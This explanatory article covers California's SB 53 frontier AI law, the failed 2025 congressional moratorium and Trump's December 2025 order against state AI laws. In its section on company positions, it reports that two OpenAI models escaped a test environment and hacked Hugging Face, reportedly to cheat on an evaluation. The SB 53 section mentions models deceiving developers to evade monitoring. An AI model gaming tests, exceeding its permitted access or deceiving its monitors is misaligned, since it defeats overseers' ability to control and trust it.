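# California and the federal attempts to override state AI laws

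## SB 53 and the failed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

US states, not Congress, have written most of the laws specific to artificial intelligence (AI), and California has written the most. In 2025 Republicans in Congress, and then President Donald Trump, tried to stop states from enforcing such laws. During that fight, California passed its most ambitious AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, commonly called SB 53. It requires the companies that build the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote the law, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still in force that December.

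The attempts to override such laws all rely on preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which puts valid federal law above state law when the two conflict. Congress can preempt expressly, by stating in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. It can also preempt by implication, when federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state rules, when nobody could obey both sets of rules, or when a state law would obstruct Congress's goals. A president cannot preempt state law alone. He can tell federal agencies to use the powers Congress has given them, and he can send the Justice Department to court, but the department would have to identify the federal statute or part of the Constitution that the state law violates.

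Express preemption often takes effect through lawsuits that companies bring or defend. The Airline Deregulation Act, for instance, forbids states to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium*, Arnold and Bullock (2025) point out that courts have let private parties sue under the act to block state enforcement. A company that expects a state to sue can ask a federal judge to declare the state law void. If the state has already sued, the company can raise preemption as a defense.

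### The House text

The moratorium began as a subsection of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and spending measures. The version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved on 13 May 2025 would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" (quoted in Hung 2026). Republicans narrowed it slightly before the House voted. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the revised ban covered laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" systems that had entered interstate commerce, but exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214.

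The moratorium had two other exceptions from early on. One let states keep any law that removed legal obstacles to AI or made it easier to deploy, as Gross noted in May in *U.S. House Republicans aim to ban state-level AI laws for 10 years*. The other, listed in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025), covered laws of general applicability, which are not specific to AI, such as consumer protection or public nuisance law. A state could still prosecute a fraudster who used a chatbot, but it could not enforce a rule written for chatbots unless the rule was criminal or helped the AI industry.

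The moratorium would have let states pass AI laws but not enforce them. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that many states would keep legislating under those terms. Her *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* lists the statutes at risk. California's included laws that require developers to disclose what data they trained on, require AI-generated content to carry a mark of its origin, require social media platforms to take down sexually explicit deepfakes, and let consumers opt out of automated profiling. The summary also lists San Francisco's ban on rent-setting algorithms.

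California's politicians objected early. More than 30 state legislators from both parties wrote to the House leadership on 20 May (California State Assembly, *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California’s Role in Responsible AI Innovation*, 2025). On 5 June the state's House Democrats, led by Representative Doris Matsui of Sacramento, wrote to Senate leaders (full letter in Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, *Matsui Leads CA Colleagues in Opposing AI Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*, 2025). They rejected the premise that safeguards hold back innovation, noting that California regulates AI companies and is still home to 32 of the world's 50 leading ones. They also complained that Congress was offering nothing to replace the state laws it would suspend.

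Their stronger points were about drafting. They argued that "automated decision systems" could cover almost any computer processing. The ban would also reach a state's rules for its own purchases, so California could not set special conditions on AI products it bought for public schools. The late exception for criminal penalties gave states a reason to turn civil rules into crimes. The members also reminded the Senate that Congress had drawn on five years of state laws against sharing intimate images without consent in writing the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had recently signed.

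### Why the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

In the same letter, the members argued, with good reason, that the moratorium was procedurally defective. Republicans had put it in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, where most legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But reconciliation bills have to obey the Byrd Rule, which keeps out provisions that are mainly about policy and only incidentally about the budget. A ban on state laws neither spends nor raises money. House Republicans had attached it to $500 million for modernizing the Commerce Department's computer systems and argued that the modernization needed it. The Californians replied that the Supremacy Clause already prevents states from regulating a federal department, so the department did not need protection from state laws.

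Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, had anticipated the problem, and his rewrite appeared the same day as the Californians' letter. He turned the ban into a condition on grants from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion federal fund that helps states extend internet service, to which the bill would add $500 million. A state that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing its AI laws. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) explains that the House ban would probably have broken the Byrd Rule, and that the change was a way around it because a condition on federal spending looked like budget policy. The parliamentarian, who advises the Senate on its rules, cleared the new version in the third week of June. By then its sponsors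 had renamed it a "temporary pause".

Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. Democratic committee staff told Axios (2025) that the text put the entire $42 billion at risk, which would have made refusal far more costly for a state. Arnold and Bullock agreed with the Democrats' reading but acknowledged that a court might not. The parliamentarian reopened her review. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported on 27 June that she insisted the provision make clear that it did not affect the existing fund.

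Arnold and Bullock raised a second problem, which called into question how voluntary the bargain was. The text allowed the Commerce Department to take its money back from a state that broke the condition, but it also declared that a participating state may not enforce its AI laws, a provision that private companies can take to court. A state that accepted a modest grant might then have faced lawsuits from AI developers seeking to block its laws for the rest of the decade, whatever the Commerce Department chose to do. Arnold and Bullock thought this also broke the Byrd Rule, because a right for third parties to sue is not a necessary condition of a broadband grant.

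### The compromise and the vote

By late June, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the provision, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*. The Senate Republican who mattered most was Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects musicians against AI copies of their voices, and she was also worried about state child-safety laws. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt state laws on both subjects. Critics read the text to mean that, even with these exemptions, a state would lose any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, a phrase reported by Brown and O'Brien (2025) in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

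The deal collapsed on Monday night, when Blackburn declared the language unacceptable and joined Cantwell on an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 shortly after 4 a.m. on 1 July 2025, during a 27-hour session of votes on amendments. Cruz voted to strike his own proposal, and the only vote against removal came from Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's larger bill.

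That last fact shows that the margin is a poor measure of how many senators opposed preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them, and Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine were already sponsoring the amendment. Once the deal had collapsed, a senator who favored preemption had little to gain by voting for an unpopular moratorium that was sure to lose. Cruz had suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count. According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), Blackburn asked for a recorded vote.

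Cruz said that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, and that Trump had called it a terrific agreement. Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, whose group Common Sense Media had fought the moratorium, also said that hours before the vote it looked as if it might survive. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, attributes the lopsided vote to how reconciliation rules had shaped the text rather than to senators' general opposition to a ban. Some Republicans had objected mainly to the threat to their states' broadband grants.

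Both sponsors of the amendment were open to federal rules. In a statement reproduced in MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*, Blackburn said states had to stay free to act until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and privacy. Cantwell welcomed the result as a chance to write a national framework. The vote is therefore good evidence that the Senate would not suspend state laws for ten years with nothing in their place, but weak evidence about what it would do with a bill that offered a federal standard in exchange. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, immediately said he would keep working for preemption.

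### California passes SB 53

On 9 July, eight days after the vote, Wiener rewrote SB 53. The earlier, smaller bill included protections for whistleblowers at AI companies and a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The amendments added requirements for the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report their worst incidents. *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, from his office, presented the amendments as building on the Senate's vote.

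In September 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill of Wiener's that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. Newsom then convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. The group published its report on 17 June 2025, two weeks before the Senate rejected the moratorium. It recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", and Wiener drew his new provisions for SB 53 from the report. The Senate's vote removed the danger that California would pass a law it could not enforce.

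The state senate had approved the narrower bill by 37 votes to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). It accepted the expanded version by 29 to 8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). In his signing message, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom called the bill a model for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

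### What SB 53 requires

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. The heavier duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

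| Duty | Who owes it |
|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new frontier model: release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions on use | Every frontier developer |
| Add summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large ones only |
| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk; review it yearly; publish and justify any material change within 30 days | Large ones only |
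| Send the state summaries of risk from the company's internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Large ones only |
| Report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |

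The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The Act doesn't cover biased hiring software or chatbots that harm teenagers, though other California laws may.

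Companies must report incidents including harm from such a catastrophe, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that leads to injury or death, and loss of control of a model that causes injury or death. Even if no one is hurt, a developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the 24-hour warnings go to whichever public authority is appropriate to the danger. Incident reports are exempt from the public-records law, though from January 2027 the office must publish anonymized summaries each year.

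SB 53 requires companies to write their own safety frameworks and does not set a level of safety. A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, how it secures unreleased weights and whether it has outsiders check its work. The state can enforce these commitments because a company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the Act. Companies might therefore promise as little as possible, but the requirement to publish discourages this, since competitors, journalists and the Attorney General can all read the framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of the Act's first year for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the Act's purpose as producing evidence for later policy and notes that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

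The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not stop them from telling, or punish them for telling, the Attorney General, a federal authority or a superior that the company poses a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the Act. An employee who sues must show that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who reports through it.

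Apart from those employee suits, only the state Attorney General can enforce the Act. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large frontier developers.

A company that trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends another 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning passes the computing threshold with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶, though the first run alone would fall short. If the company earns $450 million a year and its parent earns another $200 million, their combined revenue also passes the revenue threshold, and the company must meet every obligation in the table. If it then hides one incident and breaks its own framework once, it faces at most $2 million in penalties, about 0.3 percent of the group's annual revenue. Without the parent, it would still be a frontier developer and have to report the incident, but the penalty clause would not apply to it.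 A retailer with $30 billion in revenue that trains a shopping assistant with 4 × 10²⁵ operations has no obligations under the Act, because revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the computing threshold.

None of the three exceptions in the House moratorium would have saved SB 53. It is specific to AI, its penalties are civil, and it does not make AI easier to deploy. Its drafters plainly had Washington in mind, because one of the closing clauses provides that the Act does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. (The next clause preempts California's own cities and counties, which may not add rules of their own on catastrophic risk from frontier developers.)

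### The defense bill

Cruz had promised to bring the moratorium back, and he included it in a legislative framework for AI that he published in September 2025. In November, Republicans tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress treats as must-pass. The Byrd Rule does not apply to that bill, so Republicans did not need to present the ban as a condition on broadband grants. But the defense bill can be filibustered, so preemption would need some Democratic votes in the Senate.

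On 26 November, Matsui and dozens of other House Democrats wrote to the leaders of both parties. They accused the measure's sponsors of trying to slip through, without committee hearings or public debate, an idea that the Senate had already rejected 99 to 1 (Office of Congresswoman Doris Matsui, 2025). This time they also defended SB 53 by name, calling it a common-sense framework that spares smaller developers and could fit with a future federal standard. They noted that the AI company Anthropic had endorsed it and that OpenAI and Meta had spoken well of it. Thirty-six state attorneys general, including Rob Bonta of California, whose office enforces SB 53, also wrote to Congress opposing the measure.

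The House Democrats were also worried because they had heard that Trump was preparing an executive order that would have the Justice Department challenge state AI laws and would again use broadband money as leverage. Negotiators left preemption out of the final defense bill, and Trump signed the order on 11 December.

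## The arguments for a single federal rule and for California's own law

Senator Cruz and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, stood beside Trump as he signed. The three men made most of the arguments for a single federal rule. Newsom responded the same day, and Wiener soon afterward.

### Fifty sets of rules

Trump said developers need "a central source of approval" and that if they had to get 50 approvals from 50 states "you could forget it". Hendrix (2025) reports these remarks in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*, along with Sacks's figures of more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures and over 100 already passed, with a quarter of them in California, New York and Illinois.

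According to the order, a patchwork of state laws is also hardest on start-ups. Reading a statute and documenting a product costs about the same whether a firm has ten employees or ten thousand, so fifty statutes burden small firms most. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues from experience with earlier digital technologies that a patchwork is costly and confusing, and that a federal AI law will help only if it preempts state laws.

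Sacks's larger number is a count of bills, most of which never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures, cited in KQED's *Trump’s AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates*, counted about 100 laws that 38 states adopted in 2025. Republican states passed many of them. The Markup's *Trump orders crackdown on state AI regulation* ranks Texas, Montana, Utah and Arkansas just behind California.

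A hundred laws a year is still a lot for a small company to follow, but SB 53 is a poor example of the problem. It doesn't require anyone to get California's approval before releasing a model. Its heavier duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and a start-up that builds its product on another company's model has no duties under the Act. The argument is stronger against laws on how businesses use AI, such as Colorado's, which requires testing and disclosure for systems that make consequential decisions about people. Trump's order specifically criticized that law.

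The federal government created the closest thing to an approval regime for frontier models. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share models with the government before release, as described in Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By August the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had complained that the administration regularly prevented releases based on criteria it had not specified.

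### One large state writing the country's rules

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a congressional hearing that the idea of states as laboratories does not work when one or two big states can bind companies everywhere, because a firm that operates nationally has to follow the most aggressive rules (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation," he said. Frazier and Thierer extend the complaint to Colorado and Illinois in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*.

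Thierer's complaint is hard to reconcile with the patchwork argument, because if every company follows California, each faces one demanding rulebook rather than fifty. The two complaints may be true of different laws, but Thierer's is the one that fits SB 53. According to Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules*, from spring 2026, AI companies would probably treat the state's rules as a de facto national standard. Voters in other states would then be affected by those rules without having a say in who governs California.

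Voters outside California are represented in Congress, which can override California's laws if its members agree on a measure. Also, what crosses state lines under SB 53 is mostly information, since anyone in Ohio can read the safety frameworks and model reports.

### The race with China

Trump predicted that "there's only going to be one winner" in AI and said that Chinese companies deal with a single government (ClickOrlando, *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations*, 2025). He then doubted that they need approval at all, saying "They just go and build" (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*). Cruz worried that the winner's values would shape AI everywhere (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

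Wichita Liberty's *Trump Signs Executive Order Centralizing AI Regulation Under Federal Control* reports that Cruz also praised Bill Clinton's light-touch approach to the internet and noted that the American economy, about the size of Europe's in 1993, is now more than 50 percent larger. But he credited shale as well as technology, and the United States and Europe differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of regulation.

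Newsom replied, as California's House Democrats had in June 2025, that the industry thrives in a state that regulates it. His office's *Trump’s AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* reports that the Bay Area received 51 percent of the US funding for AI start-ups that the equity platform Carta recorded in the year to mid-2025. That figure cannot show that SB 53 is harmless, because the Act took effect three weeks after Newsom published the figure. The China argument counts against SB 53 in particular only if writing a safety framework and reporting incidents would noticeably slow a frontier developer, which seems unlikely because most of these companies were already publishing such frameworks.

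### What Newsom and Wiener argue

Wiener's main argument is that Congress has passed no rules of its own. At the State of the Net conference in Washington on 9 February 2026, he called it "absurd" for Congress to decline to act and then forbid the states to act, according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings ‘ham handed’ approach to AI preemption*. He noted that Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law, net neutrality rules or protections for minors on social media. Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had made much the same objection to blocking the states without a "coherent regulatory scheme", according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order*. Four months after Wiener's speech, Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Congress was still stalled, while states were passing narrower laws than they had first attempted.

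Writing for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argue in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that a state gains no extra authority when Congress does nothing. This division is coherent, but until Congress acted there would be no rules for how companies develop frontier models. Wiener was complaining about that interval.

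Newsom put more weight on the protections residents would lose in the meantime. In his statement, he lists California laws on child safety, sexually explicit deepfakes, performers' likenesses, AI robocalls and catastrophic harm, and predicts that sole federal control would in practice mean no safeguards. Wiener called the earlier moratorium "ham-handed" because it would have overridden laws against deepfake pornography, which he doubted its sponsors had meant to target.

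Sacks partly answered this by promising that the administration would not push back on child-safety laws. The order tells the officials drafting a federal bill to exempt those laws, along with state rules on data centers and on the government's own purchases. These exemptions remove some of the most popular examples from Newsom's list, but they do not protect SB 53, and their scope is unclear. State Senator Josh Becker, who co-wrote a California law on companion chatbots, told KQED that he could not tell whether the order applied to it, since only part of the law concerns children.

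Both sides can claim some public support. The Markup cites a Carnegie Endowment survey in which nearly 80 percent of Californians agreed that AI safety should come before innovation, and a Gallup poll with a similar result nationally. Neither result shows whether people want the federal government or the states to regulate AI.

Wiener's last argument is that SB 53 would make a "good national standard", though he immediately added that it need not be the only one. He wants a federal minimum, which would leave stricter state rules in force. Trump's order calls for a framework that forbids conflicting state laws, which would probably work as a federal maximum, barring states from requiring more. The two sides could therefore agree on every duty in SB 53 and still disagree about whether states may go further.

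The two sides have drawn closer on what duties the law should impose. The Future of Privacy Forum found that a discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, borrowed much of its frontier section from state laws. The two sides still disagree about whether states may require more than the federal standard, as Wiener plans to do. He predicted in Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) that outside audits, which he had left out of SB 53, could return under California's next governor. A company that wants one stable rule will see that as a reason to ask for a federal standard that states cannot exceed.

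### The corruption charges

Newsom's statement also accused Trump and Sacks of "running a con", and his office described the order as the president's attempt to enrich himself and his associates. Wiener made a milder accusation, that Republicans in Washington wanted to protect the companies that support them.

The statement identifies no payment or deal connected with the order. There is good evidence of lobbying, however. The ABA Journal describes the order as the culmination of months of pressure from AI companies, led by OpenAI and Google, and from Andreessen Horowitz. Trump said he had consulted numerous technology executives. Sacks's career in venture capital is a fair reason to ask about conflicts of interest. None of this proves corruption, and the same companies lobby hard in Sacramento. Neither Trump nor Sacks appears to have answered the charge directly. Even if Newsom were right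 about their motives, the merits of their case for a single rule would be the same.

### Newsom's purchasing order

In spring 2026 Newsom responded with an executive order of his own, on how California buys AI. It directs the state to develop contracting standards that would require vendors to explain their policies on illegal content, model bias, and violations of civil rights and free speech. It also lets California separate its approval of vendors from the federal government's. Axios interpreted that clause as a criticism of the Pentagon, which was in a dispute with Anthropic.

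Trump's order had told the drafters of federal legislation to leave state purchasing alone, so Newsom was using a power that the White House had said it would not try to remove. Newsom's order binds only companies that want the state's business, and several policy specialists told Axios that it may lack strong legal force. They still expected it to influence company policies, because the companies all want to sell to California. OpenAI welcomed the order, and Google and Anthropic declined to comment. A White House official said only that the administration was proud of its own legislative framework.

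Term limits bar Newsom from a third term, so he will carry it out only until his successor takes office in January 2027. Axios describes him as a 2028 presidential contender. Wiener wrote SB 53 as a state senator and by February 2026 was running for the San Francisco seat in Congress that former Speaker Nancy Pelosi then held. The winner of that seat also takes office in January and will be able to vote on any federal bill that would preempt SB 53.

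### Where the companies stand

OpenAI has argued both against and for adding to state requirements. In August 2025 it wrote to Newsom opposing more of them, arguing that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". On 21 August 2026 it asked California to add to SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the Act to make developers monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to require stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

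The request came a month after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI, reportedly to find information that would help them cheat on an evaluation. Most of the incidents that SB 53 makes reportable involve injury or death, so the additions would significantly expand what must be reported.

Darren Kimura, who runs the AI-control company AI Squared, saw a second motive. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra staff, technology and internal reviews would be expensive for smaller developers and could become a "moat" around established ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and saw no contradiction between the two views.

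OpenAI's 2025 letter supports the suspicion, but much depends on whom the new duties would cover. If California kept the $500 million threshold, they would apply to OpenAI's largest rivals and spare the start-ups. The new duties would also give the China argument some support. OpenAI says that its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which would be hard to say of SB 53's present duties.

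OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* calls the company's approach "reverse federalism", in which states work out the rules first and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The company is therefore not defending state power as such. Its president, Greg Brockman, backs Leading the Future, a network of political committees that set out to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law.

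Anthropic's position has been steadier. It endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and when New York's governor signed the state's AI law, Anthropic's head of external affairs, Sarah Heck, said the two laws should inspire Congress to build on them. By August 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Andreessen Horowitz also wants Congress to act, but unlike the developers, it welcomed Trump's order as giving "builders" breathing space until Congress does.

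Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that any preemption should be read narrowly, with doubts resolved in the states' favor, and that states should keep their full authority until a truly strong federal framework is in operation. But the group would protect state lawmaking *outside* cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which are very nearly the three kinds of catastrophe that SB 53 covers. Even a group that favors state authority might therefore let a strong enough federal law take over the subjects SB 53 covers.

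### Do the three frontier laws form a patchwork?

By late 2026, only two other states had laws like California's SB 53: New York, with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois, with SB 315. The patchwork argument can therefore be tested directly on these three laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, groups them around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute is a conservative think tank skeptical of regulation, but its report calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

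The similarity is deliberate. New York's legislature first passed a bill with penalties of up to $30 million and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, writes that the three laws appear to be an intentionally coordinated set.

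| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes; describes the developer's "approach" | Yes; describes its measures "in detail" | Yes |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
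| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership and business filings with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $3 million for repeats |
| State duties that a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reports | Incident reports | Incident reports, framework, audit |

Most of these details come from the Future of Privacy Forum, and the last row comes from Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York and Illinois also largely share SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

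Suppose a large developer discovers a reportable incident on 1 March 2027, when New York's law should be in force, and nobody is in imminent danger. New York and Illinois require a report by 4 March and California by 16 March, so sending the same report to all three on 4 March meets every deadline. The developer can write one framework in the detail that New York requires, have it audited for Illinois and publish it in California too. Nothing in the table makes it break one state's law to obey another's.

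Separate state laws do add paperwork and possible fines. The company files separate business disclosures in New York and Illinois, deals with three sets of officials, and could owe up to $1 million in California and another $1 million in New York for the same late report. For a business with more than $500 million in revenue, the combined $2 million is at most 0.4 percent of a year's sales. This burden is real, but much smaller than the fifty conflicting approvals that Trump described.

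Thierer's complaint holds up somewhat better. A company that follows the strictest rule on each point will commission the audit Illinois requires, which will examine safety practices the company uses everywhere. Newsom vetoed a bill with an audit requirement in 2024, but Illinois imposed one on the Californian companies in 2026.

The states have left a way to reduce the overlap. As Morrison Foerster explain, each law lets a state agency recognize a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then file a declaration that it will follow the federal standard, and the state will treat it as compliant as long as it does. If a developer that has filed breaks the federal standard, it violates state law. The states decide which standards qualify, so a weak federal rule would not relieve developers of their state obligations.

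More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three laws as signs of an emerging consensus on safety frameworks. Companies can keep using one report for every state only if the new laws copy the existing definitions. If a fourth state counted computing power differently, or required companies to report near misses that the other three laws don't cover, its law would support Sacks's argument much better than SB 53 does.

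## Whether the December 2025 executive order can stop SB 53

The executive order does not void any state law. It directs the Justice Department to sue states, the Commerce Department to list objectionable laws and withhold broadband money, and two independent commissions to look for ways to preempt state rules. SB 53 stays enforceable unless a court blocks it, California agrees not to enforce it, or valid federal law displaces it.

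The signed order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), criticizes only one specific state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. A draft leaked in November 2025 also criticized SB 53. Broadband Breakfast's *Conceptual Redline of Draft AI Executive Order and Final Order* quotes the deleted passage, which called SB 53 a "complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" based on speculation about catastrophe. The passage shows that the drafters had California's law in mind. Its deletion gives SB 53 no legal protection, because the order targets any state AI law that conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy.

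Most of the agencies had until 11 March 2026. Only the Justice Department met its deadline, according to a 22 June 2026 commentary by Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom for the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group.

| Section of the order | Task | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Justice creates the AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Justice created it on 9 January |
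| 4 | Commerce lists "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | No list by 22 June |
| 5(a) | Commerce issues a notice on BEAD money | 11 March 2026 | Guidance on non-deployment money still pending in early September |
| 6 | Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opens a proceeding on AI disclosure | 90 days after Commerce's list | Clock had not started by 22 June |
| 7 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issues a statement on truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 | No statement by 22 June |

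### Lawsuits

The Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, is preempted by existing federal regulations, or is otherwise unlawful. None of this gives the Justice Department new powers in court.

Preemption is the weakest of these grounds. No federal regulation governs how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so SB 53 has nothing to conflict with. The nearest equivalent, the White House's scheme for sharing models before release, is voluntary, and a company can take part in it while publishing everything California requires.

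A free speech claim is difficult for the department to bring because the right belongs to the companies. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the department could not sue a city for violating residents' constitutional rights unless a statute allowed it. Other courts might disagree, and the department probably has a stronger case when it defends federal authority over commerce. The department can also join a company's lawsuit, which is easier than starting its own and is how the Task Force had its first success.

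On 9 April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (now called SpaceXAI), sued Colorado over its law, which would have required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. The law was due to take effect that summer. JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes six constitutional claims, most of them about free speech and equal protection. xAI argued that developing a model is an "expressive act" and that Colorado was forcing it to redesign its product to fit the state's views. The Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, and Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement.

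Jung counts this as a win for the Task Force, and in practice it was, since Colorado's legislators then advanced a narrower replacement that he expected the governor to sign. But no judge decided whether the original law was constitutional. HR Dive (2026) reports that a magistrate judge granted the parties' joint request for a pause, and that xAI could return to court once Colorado had adopted new rules or a new statute. Colorado had also postponed the law once before anyone sued, so the state already had doubts about it.

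California is unlikely to back down in the same way. SB 53 is already in force, and the state is fighting xAI in court over a different disclosure law. SB 53 also doesn't require developers to change how their models treat anyone, which rules out the equal protection claim. Without that claim, the Justice Department loses a useful way to enter a case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the Attorney General join private suits over discrimination by race or sex.

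The Task Force would need a company to sue first, and nobody appears to have sued over SB 53. Anthropic and OpenAI are unlikely to do so. SpaceXAI is the most likely candidate because it has already challenged two state AI laws.

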